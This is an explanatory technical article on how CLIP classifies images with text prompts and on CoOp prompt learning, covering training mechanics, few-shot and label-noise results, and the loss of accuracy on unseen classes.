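# Prompt learning for vision-language models: CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe, and how they hold up under distribution shift and attack

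## How CLIP classifies images with text prompts

Prompt learning adapts a pretrained vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, to a new image-classification task. It trains a small set of vectors that enter the model alongside the class names, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Most research on the subject uses CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Three influential techniques, CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe, differ in where the trained vectors go and in whether those vectors depend on the image. Researchers still build on CLIP. In *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025) compared all three techniques and a fourth on nine collections of aerial and satellite images,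 using an unmodified CLIP each time.

### Two encoders

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

The text encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's word embedding, a vector of 512 numbers, in a table. These vectors pass in sequence order through 12 transformer layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so CLIP takes its result from the end of the sentence, where every word has had an effect. Because the layers only do arithmetic on vectors, the input can be any vector of 512 numbers, whether or not it stands for a real word. CoOp makes use of this by learning the vectors around the class name.

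OpenAI released CLIP with several image encoders. Most prompt-learning papers use ViT-B/16, which cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 transformer layers. Some early results come from ResNet-50, a less accurate convolutional network (58.18% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 66.73% for ViT-B/16). Results from different papers are therefore comparable only when they use the same encoder.

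OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, describes the task as picking the text that belongs to a given image from a set of 32,768. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, which allows about a billion combinations of one image with one text, and only the original 32,768 are correct. For each combination, CLIP computes the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors, called the cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Contrastive training raises this similarity for the true pairs and lowers it for the others, so that CLIP learns to choose the right text for each image and the right image for each text. OpenAI had first tried training the network to predict the caption from the image,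 but in small and medium-sized experiments it found the matching task 4 to 10 times more efficient for classification without task-specific training.

### From sentences to a classifier

CLIP's training doesn't use a fixed list of classes, so a user can build a classifier by writing one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns these sentences into vectors, w₁ and w₂, which serve as the classifier. The image encoder turns a new picture into a vector x, and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with x. To add a class, the user writes another sentence. This method is called zero-shot CLIP because the user supplies class names but no labelled images.

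A softmax function turns the cosines into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(cos(x, w_y) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(x, wᵢ) / τ)

The sum runs over all the classes on the list. The temperature τ is a single number that OpenAI trained along with CLIP's weights. OpenAI kept it from falling below 0.01, so the cosines are multiplied by at most 100.

Suppose the cosine is 0.30 for the dog sentence and 0.27 for the cat sentence. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns these into 30 and 27. The difference is 3, so the dog's term in the sum is e³, or about 20.1, times the cat's, and the probability of "dog" is 20.1 / 21.1, or about 0.95. At a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give a probability of only 0.51. A low temperature therefore turns small differences between cosines into confident predictions, without changing which class is most probable.

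The probability also depends on the other captions in the list. If the user adds "a photo of a wolf" and its cosine is 0.29, the probability of "dog" drops from 0.95 to about 0.71, even though the cosine for "dog" is unchanged.

### Wording matters

The prompts define the classifier, so rewording them changes it. Some of the effect comes from ambiguous class names. "Crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer", a dog breed in a pet dataset, could also mean an athlete. On ImageNet, OpenAI gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by writing "a photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of many prompts.

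Other effects are harder to explain. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared hand-written prompts on several datasets in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, which introduced CoOp. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, changing "a photo of [CLASS]" to "a photo of a [CLASS]" raised accuracy from 80.81% to 86.29%, even though the added "a" carries no information about what is in the picture. On satellite images, changing "a photo of a [CLASS]" to "a satellite photo of [CLASS]" raised accuracy from 24.17% to 37.46%, as one might expect. Adding "centered" to that prompt raised it by only another 0.1 points.

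Finding a good prompt by hand means trying many of them and using labelled images to tell which is best. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* that people had tuned the standard hand-written prompts intensively for each dataset, using all the classes in the test data. In published comparisons, "zero-shot" CLIP is therefore a stronger baseline than the name suggests, especially on classes that a learned prompt was not trained on.

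### Why not train the whole model?

Someone with labelled images could also put the sentences aside and fine-tune CLIP, which means continuing to train the model itself. In the ViT-B/16 version, this adjusts about 150 million weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. The alternative is to freeze the weights, so that training doesn't change them, and train something small at the input.

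Early evidence seemed to strongly favour keeping CLIP's weights frozen. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of the ResNet-50 version on ImageNet with 16 labelled images per class (16 "shots"), accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. The usual explanation was overfitting. On this account, the encoder has so many weights that it can fit the 16,000 training images in ways that don't carry over to other images, ruining the match between images and text that CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs. In their 2022 paper, they gave the risk of such damage as a reason to tune prompts instead.

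This explanation now looks incomplete at best. *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners* (2024) had already argued the opposite, and Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, traced the poor results to the optimizer, the rule that turns the error on the training images into changes to the weights. They trained all the transformer layers in both encoders with different optimizers. With 16 shots on ImageNet and the ViT-B/16 encoder, the popular optimizer Adam reached 39.7% accuracy, far below the zero-shot accuracy of 66.7%, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 73.9%. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 31.1% for Adam, 64.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 83.0% for SGD.

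The difference comes from the size of the steps. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients tend to be. With only a few images, that estimate is too small, so the step is too large. On three datasets with one image per class, Adam's first step was between 82 and 213 times as large as SGD's. Mrabah and colleagues then scaled Adam's learning rate down once, so that its first step matched SGD's, and changed nothing else. Mean accuracy over six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. This result makes it unlikely that the number of trainable weights was the problem. Step size may also explain the collapse in 2021, but that is less certain because Zhou and colleagues did not state which optimizer they used for that run.

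Prompt learning still needs much less storage than full fine-tuning. Four learned vectors of 512 numbers come to 2,048 numbers per task, while full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the entire model. Prompt learning also leaves the original CLIP unchanged, so a user can go back to hand-written prompts at any time. However, it was slower in this comparison. On one dataset of 397 scene types, CoOp took 1 hour 18 minutes to train and full fine-tuning with SGD took 20 minutes, mainly because CoOp ran for 200 passes over the data instead of 30. The accuracies above are for classes that the model had seen labelled images of, so they don't show how much accuracy adaptation may lose elsewhere.

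### The eleven datasets

Zhou and colleagues assembled 11 public datasets for their 2021 experiments, and later work on prompt learning has largely used the same ones. The class counts and test-set sizes below come from Zhou and colleagues, and the zero-shot accuracies, for the ViT-B/16 encoder, come from Mrabah and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Test images | Zero-shot CLIP |
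|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects and animals of many kinds | 1,000 | 50,000 | 66.7% |
| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 100 | 2,465 | 93.3% |
| OxfordPets | breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 3,669 | 88.3% |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | 8,041 | 65.5% |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 102 | 2,463 | 67.4% |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 30,300 | 85.2% |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft variants | 100 | 3,333 | 23.9% |
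| SUN397 | scenes, indoors and outdoors | 397 | 19,850 | 62.6% |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 1,692 | 44.4% |
| EuroSAT | land use, seen by satellite | 10 | 8,100 | 42.2% |
| UCF101 | human actions (one frame per video) | 101 | 3,783 | 65.2% |

The hand-written prompt depends on the kind of image. The standard prompt is "a photo of a [CLASS], a type of pet" for pets and "[CLASS] texture" for textures.

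CLIP's weak spots roughly match those OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which included telling apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species. EuroSAT is difficult for another reason. Its satellite images measure 64 by 64 pixels, and each pixel covers ten metres of ground. Dimitrovski and colleagues point out that such images differ from ordinary photographs in viewpoint, scale and texture, and that the specialised class names may not fit the language CLIP learned from.

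Many papers combine these results into one average that weights each dataset equally. EuroSAT has only ten classes and a lot of room for improvement. A 22-point gain there raises the average by 2 points even if the other ten datasets don't change, so the individual rows are worth checking.

### Four kinds of change

The easiest test for a trained prompt is classifying new images from the same dataset, with the same classes. Real use differs from this test in several ways, and a prompt that works well under one of these differences may fail under another.

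Zhou and colleagues introduced the usual test of how well a prompt works on new classes in 2022. They split the classes of each dataset into two halves, train the prompt on one half (the base classes) and measure accuracy separately on the other (the new classes). Both halves cover the same subject matter, so a prompt that has learned something about scenes in general, for example, ought to work for kinds of scene it was not trained on. The classes are new only to the prompt. CLIP's 400 million pretraining pairs may well include such images, and *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that similarity between pretraining data and test data can inflate measured generalisation.

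In cross-dataset transfer, researchers train one prompt on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and apply it to the other ten datasets. The images' subject matter changes along with the class names, for example from objects to textures or satellite views of land.

In domain shift, the classes stay the same but the pictures change in style or source. The standard tests are four variants of ImageNet. ImageNetV2 contains new images collected by repeating the original process, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-A contains real photographs selected because existing classifiers got them wrong. The "A" stands for adversarial, but the photographs are unaltered. Early evidence suggested that training on one dataset may not help with domain shift. When OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labels, accuracy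 on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets that measure robustness did not improve.

Finally, an attacker may alter the image to make the model give a wrong answer. The changes to the pixel values are very small, sometimes no more than 1/255 of their range.

These changes affect different parts of the scoring rule. New classes bring new sentences, and so vectors wᵢ that were not used in training the prompt. A new style or an attack changes x but not the sentences, while a new dataset changes both. A sketch moves x in the direction where sketches lie, whereas an attacker looks for the direction that does the most harm. A small shift can be enough. In the example of the dog and the cat, lowering the first cosine by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 puts the cat ahead, 0.29 to 0.28, and the softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.73.

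## CoOp: learning the words around the class name

CoOp, short for Context Optimization, replaces the hand-written words in a CLIP prompt with vectors learned from labelled images. The idea came from work on language models. To adapt a pretrained model to a new task without changing its weights, researchers first automated the search for good wording by mining and paraphrasing text or by using gradients to pick tokens. Later they stopped requiring prompts to consist of real words and trained the input vectors directly, as in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Zhou and colleagues, who developed CoOp, were the first to do this with a large vision-language model.

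Unlike a language model, which generates text in response to its prompt, CLIP only compares vectors. A CLIP prompt can therefore affect the result only by changing the class vectors that the image vector is compared with.

### From context vectors to a classifier

CoOp puts M learned vectors, called context vectors, in front of each class name:

tᵢ = [v₁, v₂, …, v_M, cᵢ]

Here v₁ to v_M are the context vectors, and cᵢ stands for the word embeddings of the i-th class name, which can take up several positions. Each context vector has 512 numbers, the length of a word embedding in CLIP, so the text encoder g can process the sequence as if it were a sentence. Its output g(tᵢ) takes the place of wᵢ in the scoring rule of zero-shot CLIP:

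p(y | x) = exp(cos(x, g(t_y)) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(x, g(tᵢ)) / τ)

Training changes only the context vectors, v₁ to v_M. With M = 4, that is 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers. The count does not depend on the number of classes, because every class uses the same context vectors. Zhou and colleagues used 16 vectors by default, or 8,192 numbers.

### One training step

Suppose the context vectors start as the word embeddings of "a photo of a" and the training image shows a dog. Suppose also that the encoders give the same cosines as in the earlier example, 0.30 for "dog" and 0.27 for "cat", so the probability of "dog" is 0.953.

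CoOp scores this prediction with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Here it is −log 0.953, or about 0.05.

The next step is to work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each cosine sᵢ. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, write out the derivative:

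∂L/∂sᵢ = (pᵢ − δᵢ) / τ

where δᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With τ = 0.01, the derivative is (0.953 − 1) / 0.01, or about −4.7, for "dog", and about +4.7 for "cat". Raising the dog's cosine or lowering the cat's would therefore reduce the loss.

CoOp cannot set the cosines directly, since they depend on the context vectors through the text encoder. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, applies the chain rule backwards through all the encoder's layers:

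∂L/∂v_m = Σᵢ (pᵢ − δᵢ) / τ · ∂sᵢ/∂v_m

This calculation uses the encoder's weights, but training does not change them. The sum runs over the classes because they all share v_m. The terms pᵢ − δᵢ add up to zero, so a change to v_m that raised every cosine by the same amount would not affect the loss. The loss falls only when the correct class's cosine rises relative to those of other classes.

Finally, the optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each context vector. If this raises the dog's cosine to 0.301 and lowers the cat's to 0.269, the probability of "dog" becomes 0.961 and the loss drops to 0.040. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a batch of images.

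Zhou and colleagues trained with SGD, using an initial learning rate of 0.002 that they gradually reduced. For the first pass over the data they used 0.00001 instead, because they had seen gradients explode early in training. They made 200 passes for 8 or 16 shots, 100 for 2 or 4, and 50 for one shot. For ImageNet they made 50 passes regardless of the number of shots.

After training, the class vectors are the same for every image, so a user can compute them once and store them. Classifying an image then takes no more computation than with zero-shot CLIP. Training is slow, though, because each step sends the prompts for all the classes through the text encoder and the gradients back. In *LP++* (Huang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2024), CoOp took about 17 hours on ImageNet with 16 shots, while an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors took 3 minutes on the same type of graphics card.

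### Variants

With class-specific context, each class gets its own set of M vectors. The wording for one aircraft variant can then differ from the wording for another, but this multiplies the number of trainable values by the number of classes. For ImageNet with 16 vectors per class, that is about 8.2 million values instead of 8,192.

Shared context was more accurate on average in the 2021 experiments. It did better on general objects, scenes, actions, pets and food. Class-specific context did better on cars, flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, particularly at 16 shots. With fewer than 8 shots, class-specific context mostly did worse, as expected, since it has to learn many more values from the same images.

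Class-specific context also ties the prompt to the classes in the training set. With shared context, a user can add "wolf" by placing the existing vectors in front of the new name, although Zhou and colleagues later found that accuracy suffers on new classes. Class-specific context has no vectors for "wolf" unless someone supplied labelled pictures of wolves. The vectors for "dog" are no substitute, because training fitted them to that name and to pictures of dogs.

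Du, Niu and Zhao (2024) argued in *Mixture of Prompt Learning for Vision Language Models* that one prompt can't suit all the styles of image in a dataset. They trained between 4 and 20 shared contexts and a small network that picks two of them for each image. This gave higher few-shot accuracy than CoOp on most of the 11 datasets.

The class name can also go in the middle, with half of the context vectors before it and half after. The text encoder passes information only forwards, so a name at the end doesn't affect how the encoder processes the context vectors. When the name is in the middle, the later vectors can add to it or act like a full stop and end the sentence early. The two placements gave nearly the same accuracy, but the middle placement gained more as the context got longer.

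The vectors' initial values mattered even less. With four vectors, starting from random numbers gave the same average accuracy as starting from the embeddings of "a photo of a", 72.65%. Average accuracy rose as the number of vectors increased from 4 to 8 to 16, but four vectors did better than 16 on most of the ImageNet variants.

### Few-shot results

Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and tested it on the full test sets. At 16 shots the average gain over hand-written prompts was about 15 points. The gains varied widely:

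- On EuroSAT, accuracy rose by more than 45 points. The dataset has ten classes, so this took only 160 labelled images.
- On DTD, the texture dataset, it rose by more than 20 points.
- On flowers, cars, aircraft, scenes and actions, the gains were above 10 points.
- On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 4.77 points, from 58.18% to 62.95%.
- On OxfordPets there was little gain, and on Food101 CoOp did worse than the hand-written prompt.

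CoOp's measured gain depends on the prompt it is compared with. Kamiya and colleagues retrained CoOp on the same datasets and found a gain of 60.3 points on EuroSAT over the prompt "A photo of a [CLASS]". The 2021 baseline, "a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]", is about 13 points more accurate than that prompt. CoOp's final accuracy was therefore about the same in both experiments, and a person could probably have supplied some of what CoOp learns on EuroSAT by writing "satellite" in the prompt.

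The original results are averages over three runs, which is few when a class has only one or two training images. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random draws of training images per dataset. They also allowed only as many images for choosing settings as for training. The table gives their average accuracies over the 11 datasets in per cent and, for CoOp, the typical standard deviation between draws.

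| Method | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP (no training) | 58.89 | 58.89 | 58.89 | 58.89 | 58.89 |
| CoOp | 59.62 | 63.80 | 67.23 | 71.30 | 74.06 |
| CoOp: standard deviation | 3.11 | 2.32 | 1.64 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Plain linear probe | 36.10 | 46.99 | 56.72 | 64.66 | 70.56 |
| LP++ | 63.43 | 66.20 | 69.16 | 72.04 | 74.42 |

The 15-point gain at 16 shots is reliable. The gain from a single shot averages only 0.73 points, and the spread between draws is four times as large, so an unlucky choice of images can easily leave CoOp below the hand-written prompt. Two shots is a safer minimum than the one or two that Zhou and colleagues said were enough to beat hand-written prompts by a decent margin.

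### Simpler ways to use the same images

A linear probe trains a classifier on CLIP's image vectors, with one weight vector per class, and doesn't use the text encoder. In the 2021 comparison, it needed more than four shots to match zero-shot CLIP, and it came close to CoOp only on flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images. Dimitrovski and colleagues found the same ordering in 2025 on their nine aerial and satellite datasets, where prompt learning beat both the linear probe and zero-shot CLIP at every number of shots.

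This comparison is less favourable to CoOp than it looks, because the linear probe learned each class from scratch without using the class names, while CoOp began with what CLIP's text encoder had already learned about them. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that a linear probe generalises considerably better when its weights start from CLIP's text vectors and it keeps CLIP's original temperature. LP++, proposed by Huang and colleagues, combines the text vectors with learned ones. It scores class k by the dot product of the image vector with w_k + α_k·t_k, where t_k is the fixed text vector for the hand-written prompt, w_k is a learned vector and α_k is a learned weight on the text vector.

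LP++ was 3.8 points more accurate than CoOp with one shot. With 16 shots, its lead was 0.36 points, which is smaller than the variation between draws. CoOp's advantage over the plain probe therefore seems to come mainly from using the class names, and only to a small extent from learning the words around them. LP++ trained on ImageNet in about two seconds, but it can only recognise the classes it was trained on.

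Avoiding that drawback does not require learned prompts. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) leaves the text side unchanged and trains the last matrix of the image encoder, with a penalty for large changes from its original values. This method still accepts any class name. In the same test, it reached 64.21% with one shot and 76.50% with 16, ahead of both CoOp and LP++.

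On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues also compared CoOp with other small changes to CLIP. The results below are for ResNet-50, and the trained methods had 16 shots.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 55.87% |
| One hand-written prompt | 58.18% |
| Learned transformation of the text encoder's output | 58.86% |
| Average of many hand-written prompts | 60.41% |
| Learned bias added to the text encoder's output | 60.93% |
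| CoOp | 62.95% |

Prompt ensembling, which averages many hand-written prompts, gives almost half of CoOp's improvement without any training. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the ensemble scored 68.74% and CoOp scored 71.92%.

The more informative comparison is with the learned bias, a vector added to the text encoder's output. It gains 2.75 points, compared with CoOp's 4.77. Zhou and colleagues took this gap to mean that gradients passing through the text encoder carry more useful information. A plausible explanation is that context vectors interact with each class name inside the encoder and so can move each class vector differently, while a fixed vector added to the output moves them all by the same amount.

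### Reading the learned vectors

Unlike a hand-written prompt, a learned prompt can't be read directly. To interpret the learned prompts, Zhou and colleagues found the token nearest to each context vector in CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A few were relevant, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets and "enjoyed" for food, but most had no visible connection to the task. The 16 tokens for ImageNet included "that", "filmed", "fruit" and "excluded", and made no sense when read in order.

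Shorter prompts are no clearer. *PRE* (2023), which passes the vectors through an additional network during training, repeated the nearest-word test with four vectors per dataset. For the flowers dataset, the nearest words were "bag", "paint", "pup" and "pray".

By contrast, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* found that in language models, the five words nearest to a learned vector formed a tight cluster of related meanings and often included the names of the answer classes. Storing class names in CoOp's context vectors would be less useful because the prompt already contains them. This may partly explain the difference, but no experiment with CLIP has isolated this cause.

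The lookup itself may also be unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues started training from "a photo of a", the nearest words afterwards were mostly still those words, yet the average accuracy was as high as from a random start, so the nearest words did not reveal what had raised the accuracy. The researchers warned that a vector's meaning need not match that of its neighbours.

Kamiya and colleagues therefore examined the output of the text encoder instead. They took the 10,000 most frequent words from a large collection of image captions and approximated each class vector as a weighted sum of those words' vectors, with as few non-zero weights as possible. They then compared the weights before and after CoOp training. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words for a class stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 fell below rank 100.

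The change was largest on EuroSAT. For the class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top hundred, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. Car models changed less. "Fiat" and "convertible" kept high weights for a Fiat 500 convertible, although "typewriter" also rose. Datasets with larger changes tended to have larger accuracy gains (a correlation of 0.64), but this is weak evidence because there were only 11 datasets and EuroSAT was at the extreme.

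These top-ten lists show only a small part of each class's reconstruction, which needs about 450 words to be accurate. Some of the turnover may also come from the decomposition method rather than from CoOp, because words with similar vectors can replace one another. The study did not test whether changing a word's weight changes CLIP's predictions.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) ran such a test on a newer vision-language model. Replacing each learned vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement, so in that model the neighbours capture much of what the vectors do. The learned vectors came to resemble the object itself when the prompt left out the class name, and acted more like general instructions for the task when it included the name. CoOp always includes the name, so by analogy its vectors would be instructions too. But the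 nearest words in CLIP are so unrelated that there is little reason to expect replacing CoOp's vectors with them to work as well.

### Label noise and the Food101 result

Zhou and colleagues suspected that overfitting caused the poor result on Food101, because accuracy there and on OxfordPets stopped improving as they added shots. In a footnote, they also blamed Food101's training images, which the dataset's creators had described as having "intense colors and sometimes wrong labels". They did not test either explanation, but listed sensitivity to noisy labels among CoOp's limitations.

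The gradient formula makes the second explanation plausible. If the dog in the earlier example is mislabelled as a cat, the derivative for "dog" is 0.953 / 0.01, or about 95, instead of −4.7. Its magnitude is about 20 times as large with the wrong label as with the right one because CLIP was confident and correct. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models*, observed this effect on Caltech101 after making 60% of the labels wrong. Before any training, the gradients from many mislabelled images were close to the largest possible value.

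Yet Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* They trained on 16 images per class with ResNet-50 and replaced up to half the labels with random ones. On OxfordPets, a shared learned prompt's accuracy fell from 87.89% to 73.13% when half the labels were wrong, while a linear probe's fell from 74.82% to 36.63%.

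The fixed class name was the main source of this resilience. When Wu and colleagues trained the class-name vectors along with the context, accuracy at 50% noise dropped to 50.50%. A model with trainable class names can fit a wrong label by changing one class alone. Shared context vectors affect every class, so fitting one mislabelled picture usually worsens predictions for many correctly labelled ones.

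The two findings are compatible because they compare CoOp with different baselines. A learned prompt withstands wrong labels much better than a linear probe does, but it can still end up worse than no training. Wu and colleagues' 73.13% on OxfordPets is well below zero-shot CLIP's 85.77%. Li and colleagues found the same with the ViT-B/16 encoder and the full training sets. On StanfordCars, where zero-shot accuracy is 65.33%, CoOp reached 71.56% with 40% of the labels wrong and only 40.48% with 80% wrong.

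The evidence only partly supports the label-noise explanation for Food101. With no added noise, Wu and colleagues' prompt scored 76.99%, just under the zero-shot accuracy of 77.31%. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when another 12.5% of the labels were made wrong, so errors already in the dataset could have lowered it by a few points too. But OxfordPets also gained little, and nobody has blamed its labels. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* groups the two as datasets on which zero-shot CLIP is already good. The hand-written prompts for both datasets also name the subject ("a type of pet", "a type of food"), which leaves less for CoOp to learn. In Kamiya and colleagues' experiments, CoOp improved accuracy over the plain prompt "A photo of a [CLASS]" on all 11 datasets, including Food101.

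The effect of wrong labels also depends on the kind of error and the number of images. Li and colleagues used all of Food101's training images, about 500 per class, and gave 40% of them random wrong labels. CoOp still scored 87.76%, above the 85.2% that Mrabah and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP. When the wrong labels for each class all named the same other class, CoOp fell to 79.58% with only 20% of labels wrong. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of images, but consistent ones do not, and with 16 images per class even random mistakes cancel out much less. The direct test would be to correct the labels in Food101's training set and train again.

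Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a one-line change to the loss that applies the softmax twice. The gradient then shrinks towards zero when CLIP very confidently predicts a class other than the label. With 40% of Food101's labels consistently wrong, this raised accuracy from 58.60% to 88.77%. Under the same kind of noise on EuroSAT, the method reached 92.38%, against 69.77% for CoOp. That is surprising, because the method relies on CLIP's initial predictions being right more often than the labels, and zero-shot CLIP is usually wrong on EuroSAT. Perhaps CLIP's mistakes on satellite images are rarely confident enough to suppress the gradient from correct labels.

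## What CoOp gains on trained classes and loses on new ones

A user who has trained a shared CoOp prompt on pictures of dogs and cats can add the classes "wolf" and "fox" without collecting pictures of them. In 2022, a year after introducing CoOp, Zhou and colleagues tested its accuracy on such added classes. The learned prompt was less accurate than the hand-written one on all 11 datasets.

### The base-to-new test

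The base-to-new test splits each dataset's classes into two halves, base and new. Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp on 16 images per base class, using the ViT-B/16 encoder and four context vectors initialized as "a photo of a". The model then chooses among only the base-class names for images of base classes, and among only the new-class names for images of new classes. The new names follow the same learned vectors, without any further training.

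On average, CoOp raised accuracy on base classes from 69.34% to 82.69% and lowered accuracy on new classes from 74.22% to 63.22%. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, starting with the largest loss on new classes. CoOp's figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | CLIP, base | CoOp, base | CLIP, new | CoOp, new | Change on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 70.53 | 84.69 | 77.50 | 56.05 | −21.45 |
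| DTD | 53.24 | 79.44 | 59.90 | 41.18 | −18.72 |
| Flowers102 | 72.08 | 97.60 | 77.80 | 59.67 | −18.13 |
| StanfordCars | 63.37 | 78.12 | 74.89 | 60.40 | −14.49 |
| FGVCAircraft | 27.19 | 40.44 | 36.29 | 22.30 | −13.99 |
| SUN397 | 69.36 | 80.60 | 75.35 | 65.89 | −9.46 |
| EuroSAT | 56.48 | 92.19 | 64.05 | 54.74 | −9.31 |
| Food101 | 90.10 | 88.33 | 91.22 | 82.26 | −8.96 |
| Caltech101 | 96.84 | 98.00 | 94.00 | 89.81 | −4.19 |
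| OxfordPets | 91.17 | 93.67 | 97.26 | 95.29 | −1.97 |
| ImageNet | 72.43 | 76.47 | 68.14 | 67.88 | −0.26 |

CoOp's accuracy on new classes hardly fell on ImageNet. The other datasets don't support the explanation that ImageNet's 500 base classes kept the learned context from becoming very specialised. OxfordPets has about 19 base classes and lost 2 points, while SUN397 has about 200 and lost more than 9. The gain on base classes doesn't predict the loss either. EuroSAT gained 36 points on base classes and lost 9 on new ones, whereas UCF101 gained 14 and lost 21.

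The base and new halves differ in difficulty, so comparing CoOp's accuracy between them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Zhou and colleagues point out that CoOp is almost 20 points less accurate on the new half than on the base half, but zero-shot CLIP is 4.88 points more accurate on the new half. Comparing CoOp with CLIP on the same classes removes the difference in difficulty. On the new classes, CoOp is on average 11 points less accurate than CLIP.

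Part of that loss could come from the baseline, since people had tuned CLIP's hand-written prompts on all the classes, including the new ones. But on ImageNet, Caltech101, StanfordCars and SUN397, the hand-written prompt is "a photo of a [CLASS]", the same words CoOp started from, so any loss must come from training. The loss on these four datasets averages 7.1 points. On the other seven it averages 13.2 points, but CLIP's prompts for those datasets also contain hints such as "a type of flower", which CoOp would have had to learn from the images.

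### One score for two accuracies

Papers on prompt learning usually combine the two accuracies into their harmonic mean:

H = 2 × base × new / (base + new)

The harmonic mean is 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 10,455.3 / 145.91 = 71.66 for CoOp and 71.70 for CLIP. The ordinary mean would put CoOp ahead, at 72.96 against 71.78. If A is the ordinary mean and d is the gap between the two accuracies, the harmonic mean is H = A − d²/(4A). CoOp's gap of 19.47 points therefore puts its harmonic mean 1.30 points below its ordinary mean, while CLIP's gap of 4.88 points lowers its by 0.08.

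The near tie between CoOp and CLIP depends on the order of averaging. CoOp's published 71.66 is the harmonic mean (H) of its average base and new accuracies. Computing H for each dataset and then averaging the 11 values gives 70.83 for CoOp and 71.59 for CLIP, which puts CoOp about three quarters of a point behind. Averaging the accuracies first never gives a lower result, and it can give a higher one because opposite gaps between base and new accuracy cancel. For example, if a method scores 90% on base and 50% on new classes in one dataset, and the reverse in another, H is 64.3 for each dataset, but both average accuracies are 70%, so their harmonic mean is 70.

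Both conventions are still in use. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal et al., 2026) lists published results computed the first way next to its own results computed the second way, with a note in the caption. The choice changes CoOp's score by 0.83 points. This is slightly more than the paper's 0.78-point improvement over its predecessor when its method starts from a CoOp prompt, where both scores are averaged the same way.

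CoOp's H is higher than CLIP's on only four of the 11 datasets, and most of that advantage comes from EuroSAT, where CoOp scores 68.69 and CLIP scores 60.03. Without EuroSAT, the per-dataset H averages 71.05 for CoOp and 72.74 for CLIP. EuroSAT is also the noisiest dataset, since each half has only five classes. When Marouf and colleagues retrained CoOp three times, its H on EuroSAT had a standard deviation of 5.75 points.

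### Why training on some classes harms others

Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss on new classes to overfitting. They argue that CoOp optimises one fixed context for a specific set of classes, so the context doesn't capture what is common to all classes in the task. In their example from SUN397, a context that works well for "arrival gate" and "cathedral" does much worse for "wind farm" and "train railway", although the task is still to recognise scenes.

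CoOp has fitted the set of base classes too closely. This differs from the usual overfitting to training images, because CoOp reached its 82.69% accuracy on base classes with images it had not trained on.

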